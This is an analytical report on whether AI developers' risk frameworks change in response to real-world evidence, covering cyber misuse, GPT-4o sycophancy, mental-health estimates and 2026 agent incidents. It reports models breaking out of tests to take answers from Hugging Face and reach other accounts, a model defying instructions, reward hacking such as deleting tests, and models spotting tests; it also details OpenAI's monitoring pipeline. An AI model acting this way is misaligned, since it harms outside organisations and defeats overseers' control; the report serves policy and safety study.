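Anthropic revised the RSP three times while the partners were at work, in late April, May and July, but didn't add cyberattack to its list of risks. In October it committed to a long-term effort to help defenders, starting with critical infrastructure and open-source software. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company evidently takes the danger seriously, and the omission can't mean it thinks the problem is solved.

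### OpenAI listed the risk first

OpenAI began tracking cybersecurity as a risk in December 2023, two months before it published its first report on state-backed hackers using its models. It added the category because it anticipated the risk, rather than in response to evidence of misuse.

OpenAI has since moved models up its scale because of their abilities. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated this way at launch. It called this a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. In August it took a similar approach to the Critical level with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies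 and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach. The incident may have affected OpenAI's broader plans, but the company presented the rating as a result of testing.

Both companies gave the full cyber abilities of a powerful model only to people they had vetted. Anthropic did so four months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, so the lack of a cyber entry in the RSP hardly made it less cautious than OpenAI. But OpenAI would have to rewrite its framework to avoid the safeguards it requires for Critical models. Anthropic could release its next Mythos to everyone without changing the RSP's rules on cyber risk, since it has none, though other promises and laws would still apply.

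### Did the campaigns have an indirect influence?

The best argument that they did is that they informed Anthropic's threat models. Tests can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but not who would want to use it or how determined they would be. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had evidence of both. It had seen a lone criminal run an extortion scheme that would normally need a team, and a group of spies, GTG-1002, keep using Claude even though it sometimes made things up. A few months later, its testers found that Mythos Preview was much better at this kind of work. An executive deciding whether to sell that model to millions of people would surely have thought of GTG-1002, and might have been more willing to give up the revenue because of it.

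This is plausible, and internal memos saying that earlier warnings were right may well exist. But the argument is about the restriction on one model and the rules for access, not whether the campaigns influenced which risks the RSP lists.

The case against even that limited influence is fairly strong. In October 2024, Anthropic had already named phased releases as a possible response to advanced cyber abilities. A model that could find severe flaws automatically would have been frightening to release even if no one had misused its weaker predecessors. OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra based on tests.

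After the two campaigns, Anthropic removed cyber operations from the RSP's list and made no other change to their status. It doesn't cite either campaign in any version of the RSP, in the changelog or in its explanation of the rewrite. If the campaigns influenced the removal at all, they may have made the harm look too small, since Anthropic caught both groups and the damage it reported fell far short of a global catastrophe. That would be a poor reason for the removal, because the attackers used much weaker models than the one Anthropic held back in April.

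## What happened to harms first seen in ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on chatbots?

Unlike the harms that hackers and propagandists cause deliberately, some harms come from using a chatbot much as its developer intended, by asking it for advice or company. OpenAI has added tests for this kind of harm to its pre-release checks, largely because of what it saw in real conversations. This is the clearest known case of usage evidence changing what a developer tests for. But the tests are separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company hasn't made emotional dependence or mental health a tracked risk.

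### Five days in April

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

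The rollout finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

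OpenAI's early assessment was that the problem began in training. In the last stage, the model writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

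Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 90 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63, but if the two count equally, the flattering reply does, by 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI thinks something like this happened because several changes, each of which looked helpful on its own, combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

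Before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour showed no cause for concern, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the model.

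The A/B test was also evidence from usage, but it was misleading. OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's approval and then tested it partly by measuring their approval, so the test shared the flaw in the training. OpenAI learned more from a weekend of wider use. Someone rating a reply to their own question may see only a kind answer where other people can see ChatGPT encouraging a delusion.

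Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly. Until then, its blocking tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would sometimes let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to give early feedback.

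These changes didn't affect the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised nine days before the rollout. Under that framework, OpenAI reviews an update only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A more flattering GPT-4o was presumably no better at hacking or biology, so staff had no reason to review it under the framework.

### How many people are in distress?

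Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of the company's users show signs of serious trouble. The last column of the table converts these shares to numbers of people. The lower figure uses the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, and the higher one uses the 900 million that Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports for October 2026.

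| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 350,000 to 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 750,000 to 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 750,000 to 1.35 million |

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched them. One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added together. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints of suicidal thoughts.

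The estimates are sensitive to small errors because the conversations are so rare. If 500 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches 80 per cent of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 300, and the estimate comes out at 0.07 per cent. With 6 false alarms in every 10,000, the estimate rises to 0.10 per cent, although the true rate is still 0.05 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

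A flagged message isn't a diagnosis, and the figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of several hundred million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic. To find out whether chatbots make things worse, researchers would have to follow similar people who use them more and less. A weekly share also doesn't show how long people stay in distress. A million people a week could be the same million all year, or fifty million people for one week each.

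### New tests before release

When OpenAI published the estimates, it said it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its "standard set of baseline safety testing for future model releases", which already included suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI confirms in the system card addendum for GPT-5.1 that its safety review before deployment now includes both tests. Emotional reliance is also one of six categories of tests for users under 18 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published ten months after the announcement.

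Each test presents difficult conversations, and another model judges whether the responses break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI ran the new tests on the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, a form of GPT-5. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 93 per cent for mental health and from 51 to 98 per cent for emotional reliance.

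These gains are probably smaller than they look. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Clinicians who reviewed responses found that the October version gave 39 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on mental health and 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance. Those are real improvements, but over an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another about a response only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

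Outsiders can't easily judge how good the tests are. The blogger Willison complained in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI reveals almost nothing about them beyond the category names.

The change to the tests passes the three-part test for influence from real usage. The evidence came first, since users had complained about GPT-4o in April. OpenAI also cites usage as a reason. In May it said one of its biggest lessons was how widely people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. In October it said it used data from real conversations to learn where risks arise.

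The other explanations are weaker. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance before the April update, but the company says that work hadn't become part of the release process. So researchers had foreseen the problem, but OpenAI added it to the tests because of experience with users. More than 170 clinicians helped with the October work, but they advised on how to deal with distress that OpenAI already knew about. Lawsuits may have mattered too. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports at least 13 over alleged harm from GPT-4o. But these lawsuits are complaints about how a released model behaved towards users, so they are also usage evidence.

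GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, after the sycophancy episode but before OpenAI had the new tests, so OpenAI could score that version only afterwards. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It also admitted that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

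In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories for under-18s. A month later, Bonifacic (2026) reported that the child safety group Common Sense Media had called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas. Both findings could be right, because a model can improve on its developer's tests and still fall short of what a child safety group would accept.

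### Why these harms stay off the list

OpenAI counts harm to people as severe when it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Digital Trends reports that the Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Other AI models were also involved in some of these cases, and a link doesn't show that a chatbot caused the deaths. Even if ChatGPT had caused all of them, they would fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

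The total could still be much higher than the known cases. Suppose five million different people show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT over a year, and poor responses raise each person's chance of dying by one in a thousand. That would cause 5,000 additional deaths, which would meet OpenAI's definition because it doesn't require the deaths to come from a single event. No individual conversation would look like a catastrophe. Journalists would find only a few of the deaths, and the rest would be hard to distinguish from suicides that would have happened anyway.

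This argument relies on an invented figure, the one in a thousand, and the effect could run the other way. If ChatGPT persuades one in a thousand of those people to call a friend or a helpline, it saves 5,000 lives. OpenAI estimates how many people receive good or bad responses, but not what happens to them afterwards, so we can't tell from its estimates which of the two calculations is closer to the truth.

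A second reply is that OpenAI can fix a chatbot quickly. It withdrew the April update within days, and it estimates that the October update cut poor responses by 65 to 80 per cent. An engineered pandemic couldn't be fixed this way, and OpenAI's criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable is meant to separate the two kinds of harm. The reply is more convincing for scams than for suicide, because a bank can refund a customer but a death can't be reversed. As with scams, though, the total harm from suicides becomes severe only gradually, and it is unclear whether the criterion applies to each death or to the total.

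OpenAI considered emotional harm when it wrote the current framework. It explained that persuasion no longer qualified because the risks didn't fit the criteria, but said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, though he noted that other developers do some of the things he criticised.

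A better reason to treat emotional dependence separately is that it doesn't grow with a model's abilities. OpenAI sets its thresholds on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o but handled people in distress better, so a capability threshold would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 as riskier. Dependence probably has more to do with how a chatbot tends to behave, how lonely the person is, and product features such as memory.

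This justifies measuring the risk differently, but not reviewing it less strictly. The Safety Advisory Group has to review a model that reaches a threshold in the framework, whereas the October announcement gives no score below which a model's release would have to wait. OpenAI could write a threshold for behaviour, perhaps a limit on how often a model encourages lonely users to drop their friends. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already track misaligned AI, which depends partly on how a model tends to behave.

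OpenAI relies on different kinds of evidence for different kinds of harm. In its account of the sycophancy episode, it said it tests extensively before launch for the frontier risks it knows about, while real use helps it spot "more subtle or emerging issues". Under this approach, evidence from ordinary users mostly affects the baseline tests, however large the total harm.

Other developers haven't added these harms to their lists either. Google DeepMind (2025) says it designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, and the framework's newer tier for significant but not severe harm could in principle cover emotional dependence. But neither DeepMind nor Anthropic added emotional dependence or mental health in its 2026 revisions.

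OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 includes harmful manipulation. A chatbot that encouraged someone's attachment in order to steer their decisions might fall under this category, but OpenAI's examples are political campaigns. OpenAI could also address emotional dependence in its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that outside organisations will take part, so one of them could raise the subject. But the two events that prompted the rewrite concerned cyberattacks, and in July OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

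### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. This kind of harm takes much less interpretation than emotional dependence, because there is a picture and the person in it can complain. Nobody has to estimate how that person would have felt without a chatbot, since they may never have used one.

European lawmakers banned such images. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's amendments to its AI rules took effect on 27 July and prohibit AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December. The amendments took effect within months of the Grok images, which may well have influenced the ban, though the dates alone can't prove it.

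The ban applies whether or not a developer considers the harm severe. The "malicious use" heading in xAI's August 2025 framework is broad enough to include such images. But a danger level sets conditions for offering an ability, so it is of little use for one the company may not offer at all. If xAI added an entry on intimate imagery now, the ban would explain the addition at least as well as the misuse of Grok would.

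Lawmakers would find it much harder to ban emotional dependence than to ban a type of image, because they can hardly prohibit people from becoming too fond of a chatbot. They could require developers to test for it, as OpenAI now does by choice. Without such a rule, OpenAI is free to drop its tests.

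## Did the 2026 incidents with AI agents change what is tracked?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, partly because of one of these break-ins. No developer is known to have cited anything its customers did as a reason for revising its framework.

There was still no sign of a new framework in early December. By then OpenAI had changed how it trains, tests and monitors its models, but its list of tracked risks was still the one it published in April 2025.

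### What the agents did

The most serious known case was the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) attributed to its own models on 21 July. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off its usual filters and made the models less likely to refuse, to find the limit of their abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

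The models got out of their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. OpenAI thinks they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI later found that models had also got into four accounts on other public services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

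This was an operational incident because it happened in a test that OpenAI's staff were running. The victim was outside the company, but no customer had asked the models to do anything.

OpenAI had described a different case the day before, in a post on the safety of models that work on one task for a long time. A model used inside the company had acted against its instructions. Internal use is closer to ordinary use than a test is, but it involved only OpenAI's own people.

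Other companies had similar accidents. As Constantin notes, Anthropic said in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after the Hugging Face breach, including the hacking of an Australian government website. ITPro has also traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty set-ups by one outside testing firm, Irregular. If that is right, these accidents weren't independent of each other and may reflect one contractor's methods as much as how often agents misbehave.

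OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, this time during training. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that a research model got around its isolation and gained limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

None of the incidents whose origin is clear started with a customer.

### Two causes in one announcement

OpenAI announced its main response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face incident and, "separately", early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said these developments and rapid progress in its research had added urgency to its work on safeguards. It also said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

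OpenAI's position is that the breach was one reason among several for its changes. Constantin reports that the company insisted they weren't damage control, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for the same capabilities to arrive elsewhere. OpenAI had a motive to say this, having just accidentally attacked one of its partners, but it is partly right. The finding about Astra came from tests, and under the existing framework it would have obliged OpenAI to tighten its controls that month even without the breach.

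The individual measures make it possible to separate the two causes, at least roughly.

| Measure | Likelier cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The breach | OpenAI did this immediately afterwards |
| Required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The breach | Sol took part in the breach, and OpenAI had rated it High, not Critical |
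| Required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Astra's test results | OpenAI added this after its finding of 7 August |
| Required the strictest isolation for work on Astra and cyber models | Astra's test results | OpenAI gives the possible Critical rating as its reason |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | Both | OpenAI names both developments |
| Promised to revise the Preparedness Framework | Both | OpenAI names both developments |

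(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and OpenAI adjusts it to favour whatever scored well.)

The second row is the best evidence that the breach changed something, because a company worried only about Critical models would have had no reason to impose an expensive new rule on models as capable as Sol. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on its internal coding agents, long sessions and its biggest training runs. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do.

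In the new system, small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators. These examine the model's tool use and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

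OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

An agent capable of breaking into a company could therefore keep going for up to an hour after it first did something suspicious. OpenAI has since cut the time it takes to stop a research workload to within 35 seconds of giving the order, IT Home reports, so nearly all of the remaining delay lies in noticing a problem and deciding that it is real.

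### Rules for training

OpenAI published several more documents that autumn, and on 5 September it promised a standard for reporting misalignment incidents. The standard would affect what outsiders learn and could make later changes to a framework easier to explain, but it does not add to the risks a framework tracks.

The guidelines that followed on 28 September matter more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a safety case as an aspiration because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

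The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's recommendations, much of which concern reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. For example, an agent asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might delete the tests. If the automated grader gives full marks, training makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI recommends cleaning up training data, adjusting graders to penalise such behaviour, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the graders. If a model could earn marks by sounding innocent, it might learn to do so while still cheating, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss the cheating.

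One recommendation comes close to creating a new tracked risk. OpenAI suggests measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting "blocking thresholds" for this. The company already had a Research Category for models that hide their abilities in tests, but that category had no threshold. If training had to stop at a certain score, the behaviour would in effect be a tracked risk, even if OpenAI didn't call it one.

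One problem with counting this as a change to the list is that OpenAI presented the guidelines as early thinking and said it expected them to evolve. Another is that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by OpenAI's staff and customers. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which might be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

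On 29 October OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. The change is clearly relevant to July, when the models pursued a narrow goal to an absurd extreme. But OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet the new text, and the Model Spec describes good behaviour without setting a danger level.

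OpenAI gave the fullest account of its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. It no longer gives models in frontier training live access to the internet. Once staff begin using a model for practical work, the model gets wider access, and OpenAI relies more on its alignment and on controls over what it can do.

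The review between research and internal use is new for models below the Critical level, but internal use wasn't a completely new concern. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had praised the 2025 version for emphasizing the risks of misaligned models inside the company. One weakness of the new arrangement is that OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often the group will see them.

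### The list in December

Press reports in August described a bigger change than OpenAI has so far made. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said the company was "rewriting the whole thing". In its post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect future models and the environments they work in. It could do all of this without adding, dropping or redefining a tracked risk.

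The old categories and levels were still in use that autumn. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor had been rated High on the same scale.

It is also not entirely clear who is doing the rewriting. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

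OpenAI's current list covers only part of what happened in July. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, so it was already measuring the skill that the models used. But its threat model there is mostly about attackers who use a model as a tool, and nobody told these models to attack Hugging Face. The closest entries to that behaviour are Research Categories. The models more or less bypassed safety mechanisms, which one of these categories covers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

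The obvious revision would be to turn one or more of these categories into a tracked risk called something like "loss of control". If OpenAI did so in 2027, that alone would not show that the breach had changed the list. OpenAI had already put loss of control in its compliance document in May, two months before the breach, because the EU Code requires it, so the new category could also have come from the law. A threshold based on unauthorised access during training, or a requirement to stop a run after an escape, would be much stronger evidence that the July breach had prompted the change.

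OpenAI may also move away from lists of harms. On 30 November it published an essay credited to the company, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof that safeguards are adequate before a model passes each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

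To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model a text and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For n words the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

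A threshold like this would mark a model as needing better safeguards because it is generally more capable, whether or not anyone had worked out how it might hurt people. That would avoid one weakness of a list, which may not include the next accident. But perplexity measures prediction, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how readily they break rules. The Greek trade site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

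OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Its stated reason is its finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, though the proposal could also be read as a response to what happened in July. The scheme is a proposal for shared standards and does not revise OpenAI's own framework.

### Outside pressure

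Law and politics explain some of OpenAI's later steps better than they explain its August ones. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. ITPro notes that OpenAI linked this to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in late September. Altman had also pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators.

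The breach may have made all of these promises more likely, but it isn't the only explanation for them. The work is also narrower than the incident might suggest. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and had helped investigate the breach, will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. He welcomes the assessments but complains that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

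California sued OpenAI in the same month. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the count of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the other 79 incidents were. If OpenAI now adds loss of control to its main list, the suit will be another rival explanation for the change. But the suit can't explain the monitoring rules, because OpenAI had those in place by August.

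### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed the risks it tracks because of its own incidents. The newest known version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, before the company disclosed that Claude models had got into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic had given misaligned AI its own entry in February, so it already had a place to record the evidence when its models misbehaved. It responded by pausing outside cyber testing and, in August, raising its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems.

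Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic says it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, though the delay looks like a reaction to the summer's incidents. Companies can have reasons to deny such a connection to customers and investors, but without evidence of one, the delay can't count as a response.

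The incidents also came too late to affect Google DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1, which the company published in April. That version already has the lower-tier threshold for stealth and situational awareness, so if one of DeepMind's own agents escaped from a test, the company could treat the escape as evidence about a risk it tracks. A change to the list of tracked risks would presumably wait for the next yearly review.

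Meta was also testing for loss of control by April, so by July OpenAI was the only one of these four companies whose main framework did not track a risk of this kind. This helps explain why it alone promised to revise its framework, even though Anthropic's models had also broken into other people's systems.

### Why the breach isn't usage evidence

The Hugging Face breach meets the three-part test better than anything customers have done. It came before the changes, OpenAI cites it as a reason for them, and no other cause explains the rule on monitoring models at Sol's level as well. The breach demonstrably changed the safeguards and the stages of development they cover, but whether it will change the list of tracked risks depends on a document that OpenAI hasn't published.

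But the breach happened in a test where OpenAI chose the task, removed the filters and ran the models itself, so it isn't usage evidence. OpenAI learned from it that a test can do harm, but not what customers want from a model or how criminals misuse one. Because OpenAI controlled the machines, it could act on that lesson at once, without recalling anything from the public.

The breach led to a promise to revise the framework, while the attacks by Claude's customers in 2025 led to nothing similar from Anthropic. The companies are different, and Anthropic's investigators may have been less persuasive than an angry partner and a Senate inquiry would be. But the content of the evidence probably mattered more. Criminals who use a model for hacking confirm a threat that experts had already described. The breach contradicted the frameworks' assumption that a model below the Critical level does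 little harm before its developer releases it, and a developer can't easily address that by banning an account.

Some of the evidence is a borderline case of real usage. OpenAI's staff use its models for practical work, and the models have access to Slack, code and internal systems. The long-running model that disobeyed its instructions in July was working for people inside the company. Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors, will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If its findings lead to a new entry in the Preparedness Framework, the evidence will have come from people using a model for their work, but not from customers.

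## Can evidence that arrives after release hold back a release?

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, evidence from customers reaches a company only after it has given them the model. The argument that such evidence can't work as a gate has four steps:

1. Someone deciding whether to release a model can use only the evidence that exists at that moment.
2. Nobody has usage evidence about a model until people outside the company are using it.
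3. So usage evidence about a model can't hold back that model's release.
4. It can affect only later decisions, such as whether to release the next model or add a risk to the list.

The logic is sound but assumes that a developer releases a model once, to everybody, and that only use of the new model provides evidence about it. Developers have found ways around both assumptions and can sometimes reverse a release. The fourth step is more worrying than it sounds, because "later" can mean several models later.

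### Four models in six months

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 23 April, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The gaps between them were 49, 77 and 56 days. OpenAI used the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework throughout.

Suppose that on the day GPT-5.4 came out, criminals began using it for a severe kind of harm that the framework doesn't list. OpenAI's investigators would have to notice the pattern and understand it, and then someone would have to get the list revised. The table shows what would have happened if this took 60, 180 or 365 days.

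| Total delay | Revised list takes effect | General models released in the meantime | First release the new entry could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 180 days | 1 September 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, two days later |
| 365 days | 5 March 2027 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and any later ones | A model from spring 2027 |

Releases were about 61 days apart on average, so at that pace six models would come out during a one-year delay. Specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, would add to that number.

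The middle row is too favorable to OpenAI. OpenAI would have had two days to design tests for the new risk, run them on Astra and review the results, while its cybersecurity tests of the same model took weeks. Unless it postponed the launch, the new entry would in practice have applied to the model after Astra.

The outcome also depends on luck. If the misuse had begun with GPT-5.5 instead, a 60-day process would have finished on 22 June, before any other general model came out. OpenAI would then have had 17 days to test GPT-5.6 Sol.

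Sixty days looks optimistic, though. Anthropic took about that long just to publish an account of the spying campaign that used Claude after noticing it. OpenAI took six months after the sycophancy rollback to add tests for emotional reliance, and it released GPT-5 in the meantime.

Revising a whole framework has taken even longer. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had spent the past year gathering insights from "real-world testing", experts and new research. "Real-world testing" may not refer to customers at all. OpenAI published the revised framework 67 days later, so some of those insights were probably more than a year old by then. The rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026 was still unpublished in early December, more than 100 days later.

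European rules wouldn't speed this up much. The EU Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks aren't acceptable. The developer must send a first report on a serious incident within days, but has until 60 days after resolving the incident to send the final report. Two of OpenAI's three gaps were shorter than 60 days.

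The Code also requires developers to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless they will release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases a model every two months might therefore seldom have to update its report on a model it has already released, although it must still report on each new one.

A company can stop a release without revising its list of tracked risks. OpenAI chose to pause some training in August under the old framework, but a listed risk would have obliged it to act.

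### Giving a model to a few people first

A staged release splits the release decision into several, so the developer has evidence from real users when it decides whether to widen access. One of the EU Code's examples of a safety measure is "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring".

GPT-6 Cyber is a good case because OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws, so the stakes were high. CNA reports that OpenAI first released it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks.

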